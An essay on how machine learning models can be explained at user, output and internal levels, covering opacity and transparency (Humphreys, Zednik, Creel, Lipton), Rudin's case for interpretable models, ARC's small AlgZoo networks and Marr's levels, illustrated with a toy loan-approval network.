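# Levels of Explanation for Machine Learning Models: Users, Outputs and Internal Computation

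## What there is to explain about a learned model

A learned model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Training on data, not a programmer, sets its parameters, so nobody wrote down the calculation in advance. Such models recognise skin cancer in photographs, search telescope data for planets outside the solar system, steer cars and produce text. People can use a model's outputs without knowing how it works, and researchers can try to recover the mechanism that produces them. Many kinds of explanation lie between these extremes, and they differ in what a person learns from them and which claims they can support.

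Most research on the subject is called either explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Explainable AI is the field of making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, often with methods applied after training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as going beyond observing a model's outputs to try to find out what the model has learned and what accounts for its behaviour. However, in *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) found that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction between "explainable" and "interpretable".

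### Parameters, activations and training

In a rule-based program, the programmers decide the output for every input. A lender, for example, could write a one-line program that approves everyone who earns more than a certain amount. In machine learning, Beisbart and Räz explain, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions. The dominant form is supervised learning, in which each training example is labeled with the correct answer. A photograph of a mole might be labeled with its diagnosis, or a past borrower's record with whether they repaid the loan.

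Many of these models are neural networks. A network takes numbers as inputs and passes them to hidden units, which sit between input and output. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Hidden units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The last layer gives the output, which may be a score, a category or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next piece of text.

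The weights are parameters that stay fixed after training, whatever the input. An activation is the value a hidden unit takes for one particular input, so the model computes new activations each time it runs.

Training begins with random parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times. Engineers choose the data, the arrangement of the layers and the loss, but not the final values of the parameters. Barez and colleagues write that people decide "how models learn, but not what they learn". The result is what they call an interpretability gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

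### A small loan model

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show all of these parts. Suppose that a lender has a model, network A, which takes an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, both in fixed units. Its hidden units are

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

and its score is h1 − h2. The model approves any application that scores at least 3.

Network A has six weights, which in this example were learned from past loans. Income and debt enter hidden unit h1 with weights +1 and −1, and they enter hidden unit h2 with weights −1 and +1. h1 and h2 enter the score with weights +1 and −1.

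Now someone applies with an income of 5 and a debt of 3. The activations are h1 = max(0, 2) = 2 and h2 = max(0, −2) = 0. The score is 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the model refuses the application.

### Why holding every parameter is not enough

Anyone who has the six weights and the cut-off can recompute that refusal by hand. In principle, anyone who has all the parameters of a network of any size, and knows how its units connect, can reproduce every output. Yet according to Beisbart and Räz, scientists who know the parameters of a deep network (one with many layers) still do not understand its dynamics. The units interact in such complicated ways that the scientists cannot easily match a unit's activity to anything they recognise in the data.

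Part of the difficulty is that a parameter's effect depends on the input and on the other parameters, and a large network has billions of them. In network A, the weight from debt into h1 matters for the applicant above. For someone with an income of 3 and a debt of 5, h1 is zero and would stay zero if that weight were slightly larger or smaller.

In work that Beisbart and Räz review, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that a neural network can count as a causal network, so a causal explanation of its outputs is already available, however hard it may be to understand. Beisbart and Räz find the resulting distinction between explaining and interpreting rather stipulative. They point out that computer scientists who work on the problem want to understand the model itself, not just clarify an explanation they already have. That seems right for anyone who asks why a model behaves as it does, since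 a complete list of its multiplications would do little to help them understand.

Size is only part of what makes a model hard to explain. The best evidence for this comes from *AlgZoo*, a public collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released it in January 2026. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. These are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and carry their hidden activations forward from step to step.

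ARC's standard for explaining such a network is demanding because it requires deducing the network's accuracy from its weights. One can always estimate the accuracy by sampling, which means running the network on many random sequences and counting the mistakes, but that doesn't meet the standard.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers, so the correct answer is the position of the smaller one. The network is wrong on about one input in 13,000. ARC explained this error rate using the difference between the network's two output scores, whose sign decides the answer. The difference always has the form a × (first number) − b × (second number), where a and b are positive and depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input falls in. In four regions, the relative sizes of a and b guarantee the correct answer. In the other two, a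 and b agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network's dividing line is at a very slight angle to the true one. The sliver between the lines takes up about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or one input in 13,000.

This explanation is complete, but it took considerable work for a network with only ten parameters. For a network with 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%, checking region by region was no longer good enough, so the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to shorten the work. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network. The next one they studied at length has 432 parameters and sixteen hidden units, and it takes sequences of ten numbers as input. Its accuracy is 95.3%, and they have not managed to derive that figure from the weights.

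They found roles for five of the sixteen hidden units. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a running maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. Most of the remaining eleven units have much denser connections. In the comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader fitted the activations of four units with a formula built from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Jacob Hilton of ARC later described the progress on these models as "fairly marginal".

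ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a way to calculate the average output of a layered network from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the method sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular departures from the random pattern important, and the method would need a way to identify those departures and account for them.

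Under a looser standard than ARC's, what is known about the five units would count as partial progress, and there are useful partial accounts of much larger models. *AlgZoo* is therefore weak evidence about how far research on internal structure can get. It is strong evidence for the narrower point that a model can be fully open to inspection and still unexplained. Anybody can download all 432 parameters and measure the 95.3% accuracy, but nobody can yet explain, in ARC's sense, why those parameters produce that accuracy.

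### Using a model without knowing its structure

Many people who work with a model don't need such a derivation. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a light switch to illustrate Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between functional and structural understanding. Functional understanding is knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, which is enough to operate the switch. Structural understanding is knowing that the switch closes an electrical circuit and that the current heats the filament until it glows. This knowledge carries over to many other circuits.

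A loan officer can have a functional understanding of network A, which means knowing what to enter, how to read the result, and how often the model is right. Income and debt must be entered in the units the model uses, because a debt entered in euros instead of thousands of euros would make the score useless. The officer also has to know that a score of 2 means refusal, not a 2% chance of default.

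That last item isn't in the weights. They determine the score of every possible applicant, but how many approved applicants will repay depends on the borrowers, so someone has to count. (ARC's accuracy figures also assume a particular kind of input, numbers drawn from a standard bell curve.) *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is currently revising, calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, a record of the test method, and measures such as the rates of false positives and false negatives. For the lender, these would be approvals that end in default and refusals of people who would have repaid. The wrongful refusals are hard to count because the people refused never had a chance to repay.

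An engineer might understand network A completely without knowing whether it is a good model, and a loan officer might have a reliable error rate without knowing what a hidden unit is. Researchers disagree about how much the officer misses. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that reliable deployment does not necessarily require explaining algorithmic processes to end users, and that confusion arises when people mix up the algorithmic level with the level of observable behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept that tests of behaviour are fast, cheap and indispensable, but they worry that a model can score well by using a brittle shortcut that fails once conditions change, and that the test score alone would not reveal this. Both positions can be correct about different uses. A loan officer can rely on the error rate if next year's applicants resemble those in the test, but less so if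 the applicants are about to change.

### Three levels of explanation

Many of the questions people ask about a model fall between how to use it and how it is structured internally. It helps to sort explanations into three levels by what they account for.

| Level | What the explanation accounts for | Sample question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| User-level | How someone can operate, rely on, contest or correct the system in practice | What can the applicant do if the lender has recorded the debt wrongly? |
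| Output-level | Why the model gave a particular output for a particular input | Why did an income of 5 and a debt of 3 lead to a refusal? |
| Internal | The computation inside the model that produces its behaviour | How does the network turn income and debt into a score? |

A user-level explanation covers more than the operating instructions, and much of it may concern things outside the model. For example, a good answer to the question about the wrong debt figure would include who keeps the records, how to get them changed and whether a member of staff can overrule the model, none of which appears in the six weights.

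An output-level explanation covers a single case. An investigator can look for one from outside the model, by changing the inputs and observing how the decision changes, or from inside, by tracing the activations for that applicant. An internal explanation answers a more general question, which *Position* (2026) phrases as "How does the model transform inputs into outputs?" An answer for network A would have to hold for applicants with any income and debt, including those the lender has never met.

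The levels therefore overlap at the edges, and other authors divide them differently. NIST (2021) uses a simpler division between interpreting an output and explaining it, which comes close to separating the user's level from the internal one. It defines interpreting an output as relating it to the system's purpose and to the goals, values and preferences of its users, and explaining it as accurately describing the mechanism that led to it, often so that somebody can improve the algorithm.

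## Whether "transparent" and "opaque" are enough

A model can be more opaque to one person than to another. An engineer and a loan officer who both work with network A, for example, know very different things about it. People often divide models into transparent ones and opaque ones, or "black boxes", without accounting for this difference. One of the most influential definitions of opacity starts from it.

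### Opacity as missing knowledge

This definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") to a person X at a time t if X does not know at least one of its epistemically relevant elements at t. For the process to be transparent, X must know all of these elements.

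In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies this definition to machine learning and stresses that opacity is relative to an agent and depends on what that agent knows. Network A is opaque to a loan officer who has never seen the six weights, but it may be transparent to the engineer. If the engineer explained it to the officer, it would stop being opaque to the officer, even though the network had not changed. Humphreys gives a scientific example. Computers can only approximate the solutions to many of the equations that scientists use. If mathematicians found exact solutions, he argues, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

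Which elements are relevant also varies. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to matter. Zednik suggests that an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. It could be a weight, a pattern spread across many hidden units, or an object in a photograph. Some deep networks represent abstract properties of their training data in ways that don't correspond to individual weights. Zednik argues that in these cases the representations are far more relevant to explaining the network's behaviour than the weights are.

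The definition is strict, because a single missing element makes a process opaque. A network with sixteen hidden units is as opaque to someone who understands fifteen of them as to someone who has never heard of the network. Humphreys notes in a footnote that readers could define partial and full opacity, but he does not do so himself.

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thinks this is true of most processes in computational science, since no human can examine and justify every step. Beisbart and Räz point out that people also cannot follow a deep network's calculations in reasonable time, during either training or use. But Zednik takes "impossible" to depend on practical limits of time, money and computing power. If he is right, better methods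 of analysis could make some essentially opaque systems less opaque.

### Why the knowledge is missing

People can also lack knowledge for reasons that have little to do with the limits of the human mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites Jenna Burrell for three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, a lack of technical training, and the size or complexity of the model. Burrell describes the last as a mismatch between mathematical optimization in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

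The distinction matters because the remedies differ. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation indicates people could understand the formula if the company published it. Publishing the formula would be enough for a trained reader, but a defendant without that training would also need someone to explain it.

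Neither remedy helps with ARC's 432-parameter network, because its weights are already public and the people studying it are experts. The network is also small enough for a person to follow its steps. It is hard to explain because of the form in which it stores its solution, so Burrell's word "mismatch" fits this case better than "size".

Opacity can also grow over time. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models will make organisations more opaque as they replace administrative and design steps that people could previously survey. A lending department might become hard to understand within a year, even for the staff who run it. The essay also applies Humphreys's definition to the models themselves, arguing that neither an instance of a language model such as Opus 4.8 nor its user has insight into the model's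 machinery.

### Three kinds of transparency in a model

If opacity is missing knowledge, we can ask what knowledge would remove it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency: transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of its training.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for network A. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton notes that human capacities are limited enough to keep disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. It is also unclear whether the person must be able to follow a single decision or take in the whole model. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain amount. A full tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep has more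 than a million endpoints, but each applicant answers only twenty questions, so a clerk could easily trace one decision but could not survey the whole tree.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In network A, for example, h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt, and h2 is the amount by which debt exceeds income. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable, because the inputs themselves must make sense to people. Even in a decomposable model, an intuitive reading can mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who read the weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction wrong.

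*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that modern deep learning offered no such guarantee, and that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

Later authors use the same terms differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) takes algorithmic transparency to mean understanding the procedure that produces an output, not the one that trains the model. Its example is a method that finds the stored case most similar to a new one and copies that case's label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also applies the term to the path from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent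 too. On Lipton's definitions this is a mistake, because a patient person could work through ARC's 432-parameter network by hand without being able to say what most of its hidden units are for.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel starts with scientific computing in general. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, focuses on the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users, and distinguishes three things they might know about a program.

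*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Programmers can lack this knowledge even of software they wrote themselves, as climate models show. Scientists assemble these models from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and each time they add one, they adjust the rest to fit. Many of these adjustments are kludges, local patches that make the software work but have no basis in theory. Nobody can say, for example, that such a patch represents raindrop formation more accurately. A climate model may therefore appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though its patches change what it calculates.

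*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and ways, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to know how a particular program works. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran). When they compared the results, they discovered coding errors and had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration. Cosmologists had been using the packages without knowing about the integration errors.

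In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel objects that speed isn't the problem, since a programmer can use the code and logs to understand a simple calculation that ran too fast to watch. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still not know how the steps combine to produce the result. She has a related objection to Lipton's simulatability, which is that following one input to its output reveals only one path through a program, and that path could be unusually simple. To understand the whole program, a person needs to know how its parts relate.

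*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular execution, on particular hardware and data. Balloon-borne telescopes that measure the radiation left over from the early universe are exposed to cosmic rays, which can flip a stored 0 to a 1 and corrupt the data. Engineers therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair them. Reading the code would not reveal a flipped bit, because the code is correct. Creel also counts problems with input data as part of run transparency. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, a risk score based on past arrests will reproduce the bias, even if its algorithm is sound.

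### Whether the three forms come apart

Creel claims that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. The cosmic-ray case supports her claim well, since a scientist could know both the algorithm and the code thoroughly and still miss the flipped bit. A person can also know an algorithm without knowing its code. The two hidden units in network A always combine to give h1 − h2 = x1 − x2, so the engineer could tell the loan officer that the model approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 3. The officer would then know the exact rule without knowing anything about the hidden units.

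The comparison of CLASS and CAMB is less clear-cut. The scientists knew which calculation they intended, but while the code contained errors, the software carried out a slightly different one. Strictly speaking, they did not know which algorithm it followed, so they had also lost some functional transparency.

Structural transparency without functional transparency is harder to find. Creel defines structural transparency as knowing how a program carries out a particular algorithm, which requires knowing which algorithm it is. Someone could have structural transparency alone only if it meant something weaker, such as knowing a program's parts and their connections. Creel seems to have this weaker sense in mind when she discusses small neural networks, where someone can trace the response of every unit and still not know why the network classifies an image correctly. Her claim that the two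 forms are fully independent is therefore too strong under her own definitions. But a complete list of a program's parts may still not reveal its algorithm, and this is the point she needs against Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into steps would reveal it.

### Where a trained network fits

A trained network involves two algorithms, the one that trained it and the one it learned. Creel applies "functional transparency" to both and encourages others to add finer divisions, which show where knowledge is missing.

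| What a skilled person might know | About the training program | About the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: which algorithm | Known: adjust the parameters to lower the loss, and repeat | Usually unknown: the general rule that turns inputs into outputs |
| Structural: how it is realized | Known to anyone with the code | Every weight and connection is open to inspection, but usually not how they add up to a rule |
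| Run: what happened this time | The data, their order, the random starting parameters and the hardware, if the developer kept records | The input, the activations and the hardware, if the person runs the model |

Hatherley and colleagues use the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between *training opacity*, where experts cannot tell how the data led to the parameters, and *inference opacity*, where they cannot tell why an input leads to an output. Training opacity arises because learning is highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. The entries for training should therefore not suggest that anyone can predict its result.

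Creel's notion of a run is also awkward here, because it could mean either the training or a single later use. Google researchers repeatedly altered random noise to make an image classifier label it a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the arms lifting them, probably because few training photographs showed a dumbbell on its own. Creel counts this as run transparency, since it uncovered a feature of the training data. But the researchers also learned that arms raise the classifier's score for "dumbbell", which is part of the rule the classifier follows, so the finding improved functional transparency too.

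Some ignorance about a model does not fit any cell of the table. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* discusses a DeepMind model that predicts declining kidney function from regularities in a vast number of variables. The model is complex, and people may also lack evidence or theory connecting it to the disease. A doctor might know exactly how even a very simple formula works and still not know why it predicts illness.

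### Three hard cases

Suppose that the lender replaces network A with a linear model that has 5,000 inputs:

score = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + w5000x5000

Most people would call this model transparent, and it has Lipton's algorithmic transparency. In Creel's terms, everyone knows that the algorithm is a weighted sum. But at ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost fourteen hours to score one applicant. Whether the model is decomposable depends on its inputs. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work on raw data that people recognise. He concludes that a sufficiently large linear model could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

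ARC's 432-parameter network is a good test of that conclusion. For each of the ten numbers in a sequence, it uses 16 weights on the new number and 256 between hidden units, then another 160 at the end to produce its output scores. That makes 2,880 multiplications, or eight hours at the same pace. By the standard of simulatability, the network is more transparent than the linear model. Yet anyone who has the linear model's weights knows immediately that raising one input by one unit changes the score by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. Nobody has an equally simple rule for the network. This counts against simulatability as a general measure of understanding, because the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to how much a person can conclude without doing it.

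A large language model with published weights is the third case. Anybody with enough computing power can run the model and record its activations, but the parameters do not by themselves explain what it has learned, any more than they did for ARC's network. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* lists other things that may remain secret: the training data and how developers filtered them, the design and training process, and the way companies build models into products and monitor the outputs. A company's customer may not even know which instructions the company adds to each request. Calling such a model either "transparent" or "opaque" would therefore be misleading.

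"Transparent" is better understood as shorthand for a claim about who knows what. "The weights of this model are available to any engineer" and "the applicant knows which debt figure the lender used" are both claims about transparency, but either can be true without the other. If a regulator requires a lender to be transparent without specifying who must know what, the lender could respond by providing only a file of the model's six weights.

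### Rudin's case for a sharp line

There is still a strong argument for keeping a two-way distinction, at least when someone has to choose a model for decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models that are interpretable by design for these decisions. She accepts that interpretability has no single definition and comes in degrees. In her usage, an interpretable model generally has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what is known about the subject. She distinguishes sharply between a model whose own calculation serves as its explanation and a black box that needs a second model to supply one, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

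Her first premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

Close agreement would not be enough either, because two models can produce the same answers in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the available data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only those two factors. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through such correlations. ProPublica's model captured a pattern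 in the scores but could not establish how COMPAS produced them.

The second premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

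Rudin's best-known example is a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else the prediction is no arrest. These rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

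Short rules also make it easier to catch mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who reads the three rules can see that they leave out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know that.

She also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist in many fields. She uses the term *Rashomon set* for all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best available. Finite data often allow many different models to do almost equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She conjectures that such sets are often large, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. Finding the simple model can still be computationally hard.

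Rudin uses these premises to derive a possible rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Replies to Rudin

COMPAS's failure to beat three rules is a good reason not to buy a secret formula, but it is weak evidence that simple models can match complex learned ones. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated, and no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. The FICO competition and the electrical grid example are better evidence for simple models.

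The premise about faithfulness also needs qualifying, because an explanation can leave something out without being wrong. "The applicant's income did not exceed their debt by enough" omits the hidden units of network A, but it is true. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified models meant to reproduce a black box's behaviour for every input, and many explanations have a narrower purpose. She could answer that the lender should replace network A with the simple rule. That would be good advice, but it would not help a lender whose model follows no simple rule.

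Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, and defend them on other grounds. In one study that they cite, radiologists who worked with an AI system identified lung lesions more accurately, by 4.7 percentage points, when the system also highlighted the influential parts of each X-ray. The radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule mistaken ones. In another study, explanations helped people to predict how a model's output would change with its input. Human experts, the authors add, often give explanations that do not match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. (Some philosophers go further and compare approximate explanations to the useful idealizations of science.)

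The same paper also reports studies in which people with explanations made worse decisions than people without them, and empty explanations increased trust about as much as real ones. The evidence therefore supports using a post-hoc explanation where a trial has shown that it helps, but it does not address Rudin's point about faithfulness. A highlighted X-ray may improve a diagnosis without being reliable evidence of what the model computed. If a defendant's liberty depends on whether a score used race, the explanation must be reliable evidence of what the model computed.

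Rudin concedes some of this herself. She describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of equipment. She writes that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes on complex tasks. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. Transparent models have the most difficulty with images, sound and text, where a single input such as one pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules has no meaningful inputs to use.

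### Neural networks built to be interpretable

Rudin's answer for images is to add a final layer of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, to the network. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new picture with a typical sparrow's head, throat or feathers, and adds up the weighted similarities. These comparisons determine the label, so they are not post-hoc. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. However, only the last stage is decomposable in Lipton's sense, because the network also learns what counts as similar. A birdwatcher can see that it matched two patches of feathers, but not whether it did so because of their colour, their texture or the lighting.

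A *concept bottleneck* has the same limitation. One part of the network estimates concepts that people have chosen, and a second part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. A network for diagnosing moles might first score asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour. A doctor can inspect these scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the diagnosis changes, but still doesn't know how the network got from the pixels to "irregular border". The design also loses accuracy when the photograph contains useful information that the chosen concepts leave out. Engineers can add unnamed units alongside the concepts to recover that information, but then the prediction no longer depends only on concepts that the doctor can check.

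*Sparse training* instead limits how many of a network's connections or activations are nonzero. Barez and colleagues include several versions of it among current methods for interpretability by design. In weight-sparse training, most weights are zero, so each hidden unit has few connections and a researcher has fewer paths to trace. This addresses a difficulty ARC met in its 432-parameter network, where most of the unexplained units have dense connections. However, the connections that remain in a sparse network may not correspond to anything a person recognises.

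Sparsity has a cost for a simple mathematical reason. The sparse networks of a given size are a subset of all networks of that size, so the best of them cannot fit the training data better than the best network overall:

lowest loss among sparse networks ≥ lowest loss among all networks

The gap may be negligible or large, depending on the task. It may also disappear on new data if the constraint stops the network from learning accidental patterns. Engineers can try to recover lost accuracy by training a larger sparse network, which requires more computation.

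These designs make different things easier to know, so "interpretable by design" needs the same qualification as "transparent". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also criticises treating interpretability as a single property. Among models that researchers regard as inherently interpretable, it distinguishes those a person can simulate from those whose parts a person can analyse separately. It limits the depth of standard decision trees so that a person can still follow them.

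Rudin's proposed rule is easiest to apply to decisions based on a table of meaningful variables, where she has the most evidence. There, a court or lender can fit a short list of rules to the same data as the black box and compare the two models' accuracy. Nobody has a list of rules or a scoring system that can do the same tasks as a general-purpose language model, so her proposal would not forbid using such a model. Its users would still need explanations and would have to decide which kind to ask for.

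## Different questions call for different explanations

An applicant who asks why the lender refused a loan and an engineer who asks how the model calculates its scores need different information. The best-known scheme for sorting such questions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's research on human vision. Marr (1982) argued that people must understand any information-processing machine at three levels: computational, algorithmic and implementational. Cognitive scientists still use these levels, and Zednik adapted them to machine learning.

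### Marr's cash register

Marr's main example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. An explanation at the *computational* level covers what the register does and why. What it does is addition, which turns a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 into a single number, 7. To explain why it adds prices and doesn't multiply them, Marr points to four facts about shopping:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adds nothing to the cost of other goods.
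- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
- Returning an item for a refund brings its cost back to zero.

Marr writes that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation for the job. This is slightly too quick, because another rule also meets all four conditions:

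total = ∛(x³ + y³)

A shop that used this rule would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. To exclude it, Marr needs one more fact, such as that any number of one-penny sweets costs that number of pence. With that fact added, his argument works, and it depends entirely on how shops charge people, not on the parts of the register.

The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine does its task. The machine's designer has to choose how to represent the numbers and what procedure to use on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The representation affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is very awkward in Roman numerals. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum exceeds 9.

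The *implementational* level covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a noughts and crosses machine that never loses, which two engineers built from a children's wooden construction set.

These levels are only loosely connected, so a choice at one leaves many options open at the others. Some phenomena also need explanations at only one or two levels. Marr attributes the afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb mainly to the physical mechanisms of vision. The brain's neurons must also partly explain why the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, seems to flip between two orientations. But few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

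### What, why, how and where

Zednik separates the two questions that Marr's computational level combines, so he asks four questions about a learned model: what it does, why it does that, how it does it and where the process takes place. The lender's network A can illustrate all four.

An answer to a *what*-question describes the function f from the model's inputs to its outputs. For network A, f is income minus debt, with approval for scores of at least 3.

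In this framework, a *why*-question concerns whether the function suits the environment in which the model learned or now operates. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that answering it means showing that relations inside the system are similar to relations in the world. Zednik calls the relation in the world f′. In network A, f connects two recorded numbers to a score, whereas f′ would connect people's actual incomes and debts to whether they repay. If borrowers with a larger surplus repay more often, f tracks f′ and the lender has a good reason to use the model. Otherwise, f is unsuitable for the task, even though it is still the same function. None of Creel's three forms of transparency corresponds directly to this question, since they concern an algorithm, its code and its runs.

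A *how*-question concerns the steps between input and output. Suppose that another lender has a network B with these hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1)

h2 = max(0, x2)

Its score is also h1 − h2. Since incomes and debts are never negative in this example, networks A and B give every applicant the same score. For an income of 5 and a debt of 3, h1 and h2 are 2 and 0 in network A but 5 and 3 in network B. If an engineer fixed h2 at zero, this applicant's score would stay at 2 in network A but rise to 5 in network B, which would then approve the loan. Knowing what a model does is therefore not enough to predict what will happen when someone changes its parts.

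Zednik expects a real risk model to combine its inputs in more complicated ways. He imagines a model whose internal categories roughly match character traits. It classifies an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky. A developer who wanted to change that behaviour would benefit from finding the category and learning how it affects the score.

*Where*-questions concern the physical components that carry out these steps. Developers can often ignore these questions because most models run on standard hardware. But some self-driving cars use chips designed for neural networks, and after a fatal crash, investigators may need to know which component holds the last data the car processed so that they can recover it.

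### The people around a bank's risk model

Zednik matches these questions to the people who deal with a model that estimates loan risk. He takes their roles from Tomsett and colleagues, who call the decision-maker an "executor" and the applicant a "decision-subject".

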